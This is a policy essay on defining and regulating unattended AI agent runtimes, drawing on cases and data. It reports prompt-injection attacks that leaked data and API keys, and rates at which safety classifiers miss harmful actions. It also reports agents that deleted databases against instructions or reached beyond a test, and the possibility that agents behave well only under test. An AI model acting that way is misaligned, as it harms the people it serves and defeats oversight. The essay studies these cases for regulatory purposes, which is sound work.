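| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent agree a plan and divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks for the user's preferences and advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for an important action |
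| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its activity log or press an emergency off-switch |

The model, the tools and the environment are the same at all five levels. The essay therefore argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unsupervised on simple tasks. Switching on continuous mode, for example, moved AutoGPT from roughly level 4 to level 5 without changing the model. If the essay is right, a law could require approval steps without restricting how capable the model is.

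The separation is less clean in practice. The essay points out that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as one that earns it alone. Its proposed measure of autonomy also depends on capability. An evaluator first runs the agent on test tasks without help and assigns level 5 if the agent reaches a set success rate. Otherwise the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer involvement, until the agent succeeds. AutoGPT in continuous mode would probably have received a low rating in 2023 because it failed so often, even though nobody was checking its actions. A legal test should instead be based on what the program may do without approval, whether or not it succeeds.

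The essay suggests that an independent body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it when any of these changed. That is manageable for Muse, which Meta hosts. But OpenClaw users choose their own model and tools, so a certificate might be valid only until a user changed them.

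Lawmakers have used a scale of this kind before. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on who should pay for harm done by agents, is modelled on British law on self-driving cars. Once a car drives itself, responsibility moves from the person inside to the company behind the technology. The brief proposes a similar shift for agents at the upper end of a five-level scale, but describes measuring the levels as an open research problem. A court can ask who was steering, accelerating and braking a car, but it has no such short list of functions to check for an agent that can use any website or program.

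As drafted, the approval rule is also too broad. A script that emails its owner a summary written by a model acts on the model's output without approval, but the model chose only the words. Limiting the rule to actions that the model chooses would fix this. The rule should still require approval from a person, because the essay allows an agent's user to be another AI agent. If any user could give approval, one agent could approve another's actions. How carefully people approve actions is a separate problem.

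### Permissions

> The rule covers any program that passes an AI model's output to something that can send messages, spend money, change other people's records or run commands.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and distinguishes it from autonomy. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it processes calculations all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has a lot of agency but little autonomy. The approval rule would cover the calculator agent even though it is harmless, and the permissions rule would not.

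Permissions are also relatively easy to inspect, since they are lists of tools, passwords and spending limits. But the rule covers every program that has a dangerous tool, even if a person closely supervises its use. Coding agents need to run commands, so the rule would cover all of them. And a program with only a web browser can still send a message through a contact form.

A Chinese policy from May 2026, separate from the companion rules, applies the idea to individual decisions. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the government wants to distinguish decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may make alone. The same agent could then compare prices on its own but need permission to pay. The policy leaves the boundaries between these categories for later. Its definition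 of agents, as systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", is too vague for a prohibition because it does not specify what makes any of these autonomous.

### Open-ended goals

The rule covers any program that accepts a goal with no specified steps or end point and leaves the AI model to determine both.

This definition captures what seemed new about AutoGPT in 2023, when people told it to start a business or destroy humanity and left the model to work out how. Interface lists three marks of an agent: the ability to work from high-level, underspecified goals, the range and potential impact of its actions, and the ability to adapt when circumstances change. The brief treats being an agent as a matter of degree, which suits a court deciding how much care someone should have taken, but a ban needs a cut-off.

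It is hard to draw a clear line based on goals. Story-GPT, the AutoGPT agent from the forum developer's test, had the goal of writing a short story about flowers. A rule limited to goals without a clear end point would not cover that run, even though the agent also planned to tweet the story. A rule covering any goal without specified steps would include Story-GPT, but also nearly everything else people ask agents to do, since people use agents to avoid listing the steps.

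The goal can also change from run to run while the program stays the same. The rule might cover a coding agent when its user asks it to improve a website, but not when the user asks it to make one test pass. An inspector would have to read the user's instructions to know whether the rule applied. Precise goals can be dangerous too, such as "Delete every customer record", which leaves little to the model's judgement.

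### The number of actions in a row

> The rule covers any program that lets an AI model take more than 50 actions in a row without a person's approval.

The number here is only an illustration. The idea comes from *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) by Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo. Osogami is concerned with human extinction and irreversible global catastrophes, and argues that regulators currently measure the wrong thing.

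They mostly measure training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

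6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

well over the threshold.

Osogami accepts that training compute predicts the abilities of ordinary language models fairly well, since most have a similar design. It predicts the abilities of agents less well because much of their reasoning happens after training. A program can have a model propose many plans, compare them and pursue the best, which improves the result without further training. New techniques can also produce the same abilities with less training. The thresholds are arbitrary, but Osogami would still keep training compute as one measure among several.

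A rule based on training compute also can't distinguish between runtimes that use the same model. Training compute is the same whether the agent asks for approval before every command or runs unattended for a week.

Regulators could measure inference compute instead, the calculation a model does while it is being used. Osogami gives four reasons why this is not enough:

1. Researchers know much less about how abilities grow with inference compute than with training compute.
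2. Several people can run the same agent at once, perhaps without knowing about each other. Each run may use little compute, but the more runs there are, the more likely it is that one finds a harmful shortcut.
3. It is unclear where one run ends, because an agent can store its results and another can use them later.
4. An agent that keeps learning can turn a long search into a habit. It then needs little compute to do something that originally took a lot.

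Osogami therefore proposes to regulate an agent's actions, because they are how it affects the world and they are easy to record. Much of the research on safe AI instead tries to keep a system out of dangerous states, but nobody can observe the state of the whole world or list every route to a catastrophe. Designers can exclude actions that are dangerous in themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon, so the remaining danger lies in long combinations of actions that look harmless.

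The limit on how many actions an agent may take before it has to consult a person would rise one action at a time. If there is enough evidence that every sequence of *T* − 1 actions carries very low risk, regulators may treat sequences of *T* actions as low-risk and allow them. For example, enough evidence about sequences of 49 actions would let regulators raise the limit to 50. Osogami acknowledges that this would slow the growth of autonomy and says the slowdown is intentional.

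This idea is attractive partly because runtimes already count steps. The pseudocode for the basic loop has a maximum, and AutoGPT has an option to limit cycles in continuous mode. But the safety argument is weaker than it looks. AutoGPT's prompt listed 20 commands. Ignoring the details of each command, that allows 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences of five commands and about 10 trillion of ten. Nobody can test them all, so the evidence has to come from a sample. Osogami also warns that an agent might behave well until a certain date or whenever it recognises a test, in which case a clean record at 49 steps would be weak evidence about the fiftieth. Raising the limit from 50 to 1,000 one step at a time also takes 950 decisions, each adding a risk too small to worry about, but the combined risk might be large.

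Another problem is that an action's safety depends on context. Deleting a folder may be routine or disastrous, depending on the folder. Osogami answers that a permitted sequence should be safe from any normal starting point, and that the starting point may matter less as a sequence gets longer. He admits that the mathematical condition behind this hope rarely holds in the real world.

Osogami does not settle which actions to count, but he suggests counting only those with real effects, such as calls to outside services or dealings with people, and ignoring internal reasoning. When several agents work together, he would count all their actions as one connected set. A central controller can keep this count, and separate agents could report to one another, but he has no solution for agents that unknowingly contribute to the same result.

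The proposal would be much stricter for agents with a command line. Osogami would require developers or deployers to describe every kind of action an agent may take, and he considers an agent unfit for release if its possible actions are too open-ended to check. Mini-swe-agent and most other coding agents would therefore probably fail this requirement before anyone counted their actions.

### Six test cases

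The differences between the five rules are easiest to see in specific cases. The rules are meant to cover programs that let a model choose and carry out a series of consequential actions without anyone checking them.

- **Email script.** Every night, a script has a model summarise 80 emails one by one, then sends the summaries to their owner.
- **Customer-service bot.** A shop's bot can look up orders and issue refunds of up to £20. It rarely takes more than three actions before the customer writes again.
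- **Coding agent, asking on.** An agent on a programmer's laptop runs 120 commands to make a failing test pass. The programmer approves each one.
- **Coding agent, asking off.** The same agent runs the same 120 commands without approval.
- **Hosted shopping agent.** A user asks for help furnishing a flat for under £2,000. The agent takes 200 steps to browse shops and fill baskets, and asks before each payment.
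- **Self-written loop.** A user asks a coding agent to keep an online shop's sales growing. The model writes a new runtime, and the user approves the one command that starts it. The new program then takes 400 actions, including emailing customers.

| Case | Intended target? | Loop | No approval | Permissions | Open-ended goal | Over 50 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email script | No | No | **Yes** | **Yes** | No | No |
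| Customer-service bot | No | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | No | No |
| Coding agent, asking on | No | **Yes** | No | **Yes** | No | No |
| Coding agent, asking off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Hosted shopping agent | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on which actions count |
| Self-written loop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the count includes the new program |

*Bold marks a wrong answer.*

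The permissions rule covers all six cases, so it does not distinguish between them. The open-ended goal rule makes one serious mistake, which is to miss the unattended coding agent, one of the clearest targets. The action limit makes no definite mistakes. The approval rule is in effect an action limit of zero, and so covers the customer-service bot, which the higher limit exempts.

The self-written loop is the hardest case for any rule that relies on a program's own records. The coding agent's log contains only one approved command. The 400 actions that follow come from a program that did not exist when the user gave the instruction and that may keep no log.

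### The most workable definition

Of these definitions, a limit on consecutive unapproved actions works best, with additions from the others. It should apply only to actions the model chooses, and should include the actions of any program or agent that the original agent starts. It also needs a list of permissions, because an agent can do serious damage with its first action. For example, deleting a company's database may take one command, which a limit of 50 actions would not prevent.

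The rule covers a program while it lets an AI model choose and carry out either a listed high-risk action or more than a set number of other actions in a row without a person approving each one. Actions by any other program or agent that the program starts count toward that number.

The list might include payments, deletions outside a workspace and messages to strangers. The rule does not cover the email script or the coding agent that asks for approval. It also does not cover the customer-service bot, unless the list includes small refunds. It covers the unattended coding agent once it runs a command over the limit, and the self-written loop once it emails a stranger. The shopping agent's payments comply because the user approves them, so whether the rule covers this agent depends on whether visiting a page or filling a basket counts as an action.

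Premise 1 therefore holds reasonably well for a restriction on unattended running, but it is much weaker for a complete ban on runtimes. Such a ban would naturally define a runtime by its loop, and that definition would also cover the customer-service bot and the coding agent that asks before every command.

No evidence yet supports a particular limit, whether 10 actions or 1,000. It is also unclear what counts as one action, since a single command can start a script that deletes a thousand files. People could avoid a limit on commands by putting more into each one, while a rule that counts each deletion may also cover ordinary programs that agents use all the time.

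Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a rule covers any program that can run unattended or only one that is doing so. The autodialer law applied to equipment with the "capacity" to dial in a certain way, which is partly why the Court worried about ordinary phones. AutoGPT has the capacity to run unattended even if its user never switches on continuous mode, and anyone can remove the approval step from an open-source runtime. A rule based on capacity would therefore cover most of what the loop definition covers. The word "while" in the draft avoids this, but it also means that changing one setting can change whether the same copy of a program is legal.

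## Who would have to obey the rule, and what it could require

A law restricting runtimes could place the duty on the user who sets the goal, the author of the software, the host whose computers run it, or the model provider. PauseAI classes a ban on runtimes as a rule on usage, the last stage of its pipeline. In that pipeline, the only release is the model's, and everything afterwards counts as use. But a runtime is also released by its author, and a company may then run it for customers.

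| Party | AutoGPT in 2023 | OpenClaw with an open-weight model | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Anyone who installed it | Anyone who installs it | A ChatGPT subscriber |
| Author | Richards and other contributors | Steinberger and other contributors | OpenAI |
| Host | The user | The user, or a company that rents out servers | OpenAI |
| Model provider | OpenAI | None | OpenAI |

Only a duty placed on users is clearly a rule about usage. It might forbid people to run an agent unattended. Such a rule would depend on millions of people obeying it, which is PauseAI's objection to its own first level.

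A duty on the author is closer to a rule on deployment, because it limits what software someone may publish. It might, for example, forbid the release of a runtime with a continuous mode. Far fewer people would have to comply, but the rule would not affect existing copies. A duty on the host also resembles a deployment rule, because it limits the services a company may offer, except where users host the software themselves. A duty on the model provider is a deployment rule in PauseAI's scheme. It would set conditions on selling access to a model, such as refusing customers whose runtimes have no approval step.

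For Dots, the last three duties all fall on OpenAI. When someone runs OpenClaw with an open-weight model on a home computer, only the author and the user are left to obey the rule.

### The Ninth Circuit's answer

An American appeals court has already had to decide who is responsible for an agent's visit to a website. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in Amazon's store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the assistant from the store. On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted that order.

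The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person, and wrote that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The assistant sent screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers and received navigation instructions in return, but only the browser, on the user's computer, communicated with Amazon.

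The ruling seems to place responsibility on users, but the judges were uneasy about punishing them. They read the law narrowly partly because Amazon's interpretation could make people criminals for using an AI-assisted browser. They decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under this law and a similar Californian one, so other claims against Perplexity remain possible. Amazon can also still restrict its own customers through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman adds that a software company may become the legally responsible party if it does enough to help its users, although nobody yet knows how much is enough.

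The result also depended on how Perplexity had built the product. Ropes & Gray warn that a court might decide differently if a company's servers contacted the website directly. AutoGPT and OpenClaw resemble Comet when they run on the user's computer. Dots and Muse run on computers that OpenAI and Meta operate, so a court might find that those companies had accessed the shop's website. Responsibility for the same purchase could therefore fall on different parties, depending on where the agent runs. A law on runtimes could avoid this by naming the party it binds.

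Hacking law has a larger gap when nobody intended a break-in. Masnick (2026, *Ninth Circuit: Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law*) contrasts the Amazon case with that of Robert Morris, whose self-spreading program took down part of the internet in 1988. Morris had written and released the program himself, so the courts could easily identify who was responsible. In the summer of 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Most commentators doubted that this violated the Act, partly because no human had decided to break in. Stan (2026, *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own*) found no settled answer on who is liable. A rule against running agents unattended would be easier to apply here, because a prosecutor would have to prove only that someone ran the agent without the required approval, whatever that person expected it to do.

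### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has no separate category for agents, but it distinguishes models from the systems built around them. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) concludes that agents are systems, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about most of them. The system's "provider" is usually the company that builds the runtime around the model, and the "deployer" is whoever uses the system under their own authority. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone running AutoGPT at home for fun has no deployer's duties.

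The Act bans practices such as social scoring, but it does not ban running an agent unattended. The wording of its bans is still useful to anyone drafting a rule on runtimes, because it determines who can break them. Hacker and Holweg sort the bans by what triggers them, and the last column of this table applies each kind of wording to runtimes.

| Trigger | Example from the Act | Who can break the ban | Equivalent rule on runtimes |
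|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Subliminal manipulation | Provider and deployer | Nobody may supply or use a program that can run unattended |
| Purpose or use | Emotion recognition at work | Deployer, and a provider who designed the system for this purpose | Nobody may supply a program designed to run unattended, or use one that way |
| Use alone | Live biometric identification by police in public places | Deployer only | Nobody may run a program unattended |

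AutoGPT's developers would break either of the first two rules, because they built a continuous mode. LangChain's version of AutoGPT lets programmers leave out human feedback, so its developers would break the capability rule, but they could dispute that they designed it to run unattended. Only the last rule is purely about usage.

Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, meaning those intended for safety functions in regulated products or for use in one of eight sensitive areas, such as education. An agent that manages job applications could be high-risk, while one that books restaurant tables usually would not be. General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Hacker and Holweg argued in April 2026 that an agent with no specific purpose is not high-risk merely because someone could use it in a sensitive area. The European Commission's draft guidelines, published the next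 month, are stricter. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the provider's other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

If the Commission keeps this approach, the makers of general-purpose agents will have to restrict what customers do with them or accept the full set of duties. A business that adapts a general agent to screen job applicants can itself become the provider of a high-risk system. The EU has delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

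Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that dividing duties among these parties works well for agents. The model provider usually has the most technical expertise but cannot foresee every combination of tools and tasks, while the deployer knows the task but may know little about the model's weaknesses. Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act's requirements for human oversight are a poor fit for systems built to work largely without it.

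### Liability in China

Chinese courts have also looked for a responsible person behind the software. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* describes a chatbot that promised a user 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) if its answer was wrong, and told the user to sue. The user sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026, holding that the promise did not express the company's intentions. It also held that an AI cannot be anyone's legal agent, because it is not a legal subject. The court judged the company by whether it had been at fault.

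On 7 September, China's Supreme People's Court issued national guidance on AI disputes. MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026) describes a 24-article opinion on fault, platform liability, and the burden of proof. The opinion builds on existing laws such as the Civil Code. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* notes that before the guidance, Chinese courts sometimes reached different outcomes on who is liable when AI causes harm.

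Liability for fault could reach any of the four parties. Unlike a restriction, it lets people run an agent without permission, and a court decides whether someone was careless only after harm occurs. In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Wu (2026) proposes exempting non-commercial, fully open-source AI systems to encourage their development, while accepting that open release may increase misuse. The exemption might cover a free runtime like AutoGPT, in which case its authors would escape liability and its users would have to answer for what it does.

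### How people use approval steps

The mildest restriction on running agents unattended would be a requirement to keep approval steps on. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a long time asked users for approval before running commands or changing files, and Anthropic has published figures on how they responded.

Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a careful person would also have approved nearly all of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to a plan than to a single command.

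Many users avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched it off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. As of June 2026, almost half of the people who used Claude Code from a command line had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is close to allowing everything.

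An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that people let Claude Code run without approval more often as they gained experience. It attributed this to growing trust, but also suggested that some people were changing a default they had never wanted. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. These users still supervise the agent, but they watch it and step in when something looks wrong instead of approving each action. Stepping in can stop a long run from going astray, but it comes too late to stop a command that deletes a database in a second.

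Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Once in each session, the software replaced an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, which uses a classifier to judge each action, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the dangerous request came early in a session, but about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more other requests.

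The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary programmers. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was making its automated check, auto mode, the default. But even if ordinary users caught three times as many of the dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss about 59% of them.

Anthropic's evidence from real work is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

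### What an approval rule should ask for

These figures count strongly against a duty to approve every action. Suppose a coding agent needs 120 commands to fix a failing test. More than half of its requests would come after the fiftieth, by which point the testers were refusing only about one dangerous command in 20. The user would have formally authorised every command and could be held responsible, but the duty would have added little protection.

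A rule that requires approval less often might protect people better. With a limit of 50 consecutive actions, a run of 400 would stop for approval seven times. The user could then review what the agent had done, though not what it would do in the next 50 actions. Most of the protection would have to come from a short list of high-risk actions that always need approval. Hacker and Holweg propose a similar "traffic light" system for contracts, in which the authorisation an agent needs depends on the risk of the task. They would also list legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent.

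Lawmakers would also have to decide whether software may approve an agent's actions. Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and small-team plans have defaulted to auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. It blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and Claude then usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Under a rule that requires a person's approval, everything Claude Code does before it goes back to the user would count as running unattended. If Anthropic's results hold for ordinary users, making them approve actions manually again would let more dangerous commands through.

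One compromise would accept an automated check for routine actions and require a person to approve those on the list. Anthropic similarly recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But a regulator would then have to test the checks, which may come from the same company that sells the agent. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried to get harmful actions past Claude Code's auto mode, and its classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. A rule could also accept isolation in place of approval. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as safe but laborious to maintain, because users have to configure each new capability.

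### Caps on money and time

A cap requires no attention from the user once it is set. A spending limit of £100 would prevent the runaway bills that worried Etzioni in 2023 and keep an agent from making an expensive purchase by mistake. But it would not stop an agent from deleting files or sending confidential documents to a stranger, since both cost almost nothing.

Time limits have a similar weakness, because an agent can do serious damage in its first minute. They would also interfere with more and more legitimate work. In the earlier Anthropic study, runs rarely lasted more than 40 minutes, so a one-hour limit would have affected few people, but Codex can now work on a task for weeks. A user could also get around the limit by starting a new run from the notes of the last one, unless the law treated both as a single run. Caps therefore make more sense as an addition to approval for high-risk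 actions than as a replacement for it.

### Registration and the AI AGENT Act

Registration would give the authorities a list of who runs agents, and they could remove anyone who broke the rules. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate discussion draft that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released in June, combines a register with a right to use agents. It covers online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. Users could appoint an agent to shop, post or change settings for them, and the platform would have to provide an interface that lets the agent act on the same terms as the user. The company offering the agent would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency.

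The draft also sets duties for the agent, and its provider would have to take reasonable steps to ensure the agent met them. The agent would have to protect the user's data, avoid foreseeable harm to the user, and act as carefully as a prudent person would. It would also have to keep real-time records of its actions, and it could not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. No contract could waive these duties. The Commission could remove a provider from the register for violations and would count each affected user separately when setting fines.

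The draft's definition of a provider includes a person who runs an agent only for themselves. Someone who wanted their own copy of OpenClaw to use a platform's interface would have to register like a company, although the Commission could let people register by vouching for themselves. The register could therefore include many private users. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says that the bill, as Warner introduced it in July, is written on the assumption that people will get their agents from other providers.

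Registration is required only to use the interface. A user could leave AutoGPT running unattended on their own files without registering. Davis Wright Tremaine also point out that the bill does not cover agents that control the user's own browser. Perplexity's Comet assistant works this way, and after the Ninth Circuit's ruling Amazon has little prospect of using hacking law against Perplexity for it. An unregistered agent could therefore still reach a shop through the browser, unless the shop blocked it or enforced its terms against the user.

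The bill is closer to the opposite of PauseAI's proposal. It would open large parts of the internet to agents and would not require a person to approve individual actions. It does not settle who pays when an agent misunderstands its instructions or falls for a prompt injection. But its mandatory records would help regulators enforce a limit on consecutive actions. The U.S. Senate referred the bill, S. 5051, to its commerce committee on 21 July, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

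### Workplace bans on OpenClaw

The existing measures closest to a ban on runtimes apply at work. OpenClaw became very popular in China in early 2026, and China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026) explains that people without technical skills could install it in under an hour with some guidance. In March, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install it on office devices. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that several had to tell their superiors about existing installations for checks and possible removal.

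The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reports that some employers barred certain staff from installing OpenClaw even on personal phones that used the company's network. According to heise online's *AI bot hype in China*, some restrictions might extend to the families of military personnel. Other institutions allowed OpenClaw with prior approval, according to the news aggregator Particle News' *China curbs OpenClaw on government systems as regulators publish security guidance*.

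These are usage rules in PauseAI's sense, because they forbid people from running a program that remains freely available. They are easier to enforce than a rule for the whole public, because a bank owns its computers, can inspect them and can discipline its staff. It can also ban another program within days, without waiting for a legislature to agree on a definition. But the rule protects only the employer's own systems, and an employee can still run OpenClaw at home.

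China did not turn these restrictions into a national ban. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database published security advice on OpenClaw. A national standards committee has since written a guide to deploying and using agents, which Morrison Foerster lists as non-binding practical guidance. The government adopted its policy on agents in May. The translation in *China's First Policy Framework for AI* (2026) shows that the policy is meant to promote agents, with safety and reliability as minimum requirements.

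These Chinese measures, the EU AI Act and Warner's bill do not ban agent runtimes outright. A general ban would go well beyond all three governments' current approach, and even a legal duty to approve high-risk actions would be new for most private users.

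## The harm done by agents that run unattended

Even a mild law on runtimes, such as a duty to approve high-risk actions, needs evidence that unattended agents do serious harm. ChaosGPT did no serious harm in 2023, but agents have since stolen data, deleted a company's records and broken into computers that their operators never meant them to access. These incidents had different causes, and the role of unattended running varied.

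*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, separates realised harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. The registry classes this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. A month later, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite a freeze on changes and repeated instructions to leave everything alone. This was realised harm, the kind of evidence premise 2 mainly depends on.

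Agents can cause harm in at least five ways, and each has one case that stands out.

| Route to harm | Case | Who ran the agents | Was a person approving actions? | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Theft from a software company's customers | Suspected members of a criminal network | People chose targets and reviewed the results | Stolen data from about 200 organisations |
| Misread goal | Deletion of PocketOS's database, April 2026 | Apparently PocketOS | Unknown | Lost data and a 30-hour outage |
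| Prompt injection | Attack on an AI company's automated tests | The AI company | Apparently not | Stolen API keys, which the thief used in further attacks |
| Working around a restriction | British government test, July 2026 | The UK AI Security Institute | No | None found |
| Many agents together | Intrusion at Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | No | Agents ran their own code on the company's servers |

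### A malicious user

Criminals were behind the largest thefts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One of them broke into an online software provider and used that access to extract data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Agents did nearly all of the work in this operation, which also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 corporate accounts, in about 34 hours.

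People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents collected. Between those steps, they often worked in a style that Anthropic calls "vibe hacking". The operator sets a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password opens, and the model examines the system, writes and runs scripts, and repeats this until the task is done. This is the same loop that AutoGPT uses, but with a much better model. The operator may not understand the victim's systems at all.

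Agents that run unattended let a few people carry out large operations. Anthropic traced another operation to a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates. The group targeted about fifty organisations and had thirteen agents collecting material on a schedule, and its search for software vulnerabilities continued while its members were away. Such operations are fairly recent. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page records a case from November 2025 in which a group linked to the Chinese state reportedly used Claude Code to automate 80–90% of an espionage campaign.

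These cases are strong evidence of serious harm, but they give little support for requiring human approval of each action, because the thief would be the one approving. A restriction would help only if it stopped criminals from getting unattended runtimes. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such attacks are. Gangs were also stealing data in bulk long before they had agents, though agents let them do it faster and to more victims.

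### A misread goal

In April 2026, a coding agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the main database and all the backups of PocketOS, a company that provides software to rental businesses. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS and its customers lost data and had a 30-hour outage.

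The OECD's AI-generated summary does not make clear whether anyone was approving the agent's commands. If nobody was, an approval step might have saved the database, although most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through. A backup that the agent lacked permission to delete would have survived whether or not anyone was paying attention.

The evidence on OpenClaw is thinner. AgentRisk, a catalogue of failures for developers, lists an OpenClaw agent that sent $250,000 instead of $4 from a cryptocurrency wallet. The short entry omits who owned the wallet and whether anyone approved the payment. AgentRisk recommends human approval for payments above a set amount.

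### Prompt injection

Attackers can also hijack an honest user's agent. One of the criminals in Anthropic's account, a Russian speaker who had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial companies, planted instructions in an AI company's automated evaluation system. The system disclosed the credentials it held, including API keys for several model providers. The attacker used those keys to continue the intrusion and to attack unrelated targets, then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The attacker was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model but never succeeded.

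The AI company ran the system, which was automated, so there was probably nobody to approve the release of the credentials. Requiring approval makes much more sense here than for a criminal's own agents, because the person approving would have wanted to prevent the theft. A simpler precaution would have been to keep the company's valuable keys out of the system that was reading strangers' text.

Laboratory work suggests that agents are easy to mislead. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) summarises a study by Shapira and colleagues, who ran autonomous agents in a live laboratory for two weeks while people tried to make them fail. The study documented eleven cases of failure. Agents complied with unauthorised requests and disclosed 124 email records. They accepted false identities, which led to the takeover of a whole system, and faults spread from one agent to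 another through shared channels. Some agents got stuck in loops for nine days, which shows how weak the model's own signal to stop can be.

Researchers ran these agents to find weaknesses, so the cases are closer to demonstrations than to realised harm. The eleven failures are a selection, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the agents fail. They do show that a stranger may be able to make an agent fail with a plausible request and no technical skill.

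### Working around a restriction

Sometimes nobody misleads the agent, and it understands the goal. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a hacking exercise to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents worked without approval steps and had internet access, mainly so they could download tools.

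According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%.

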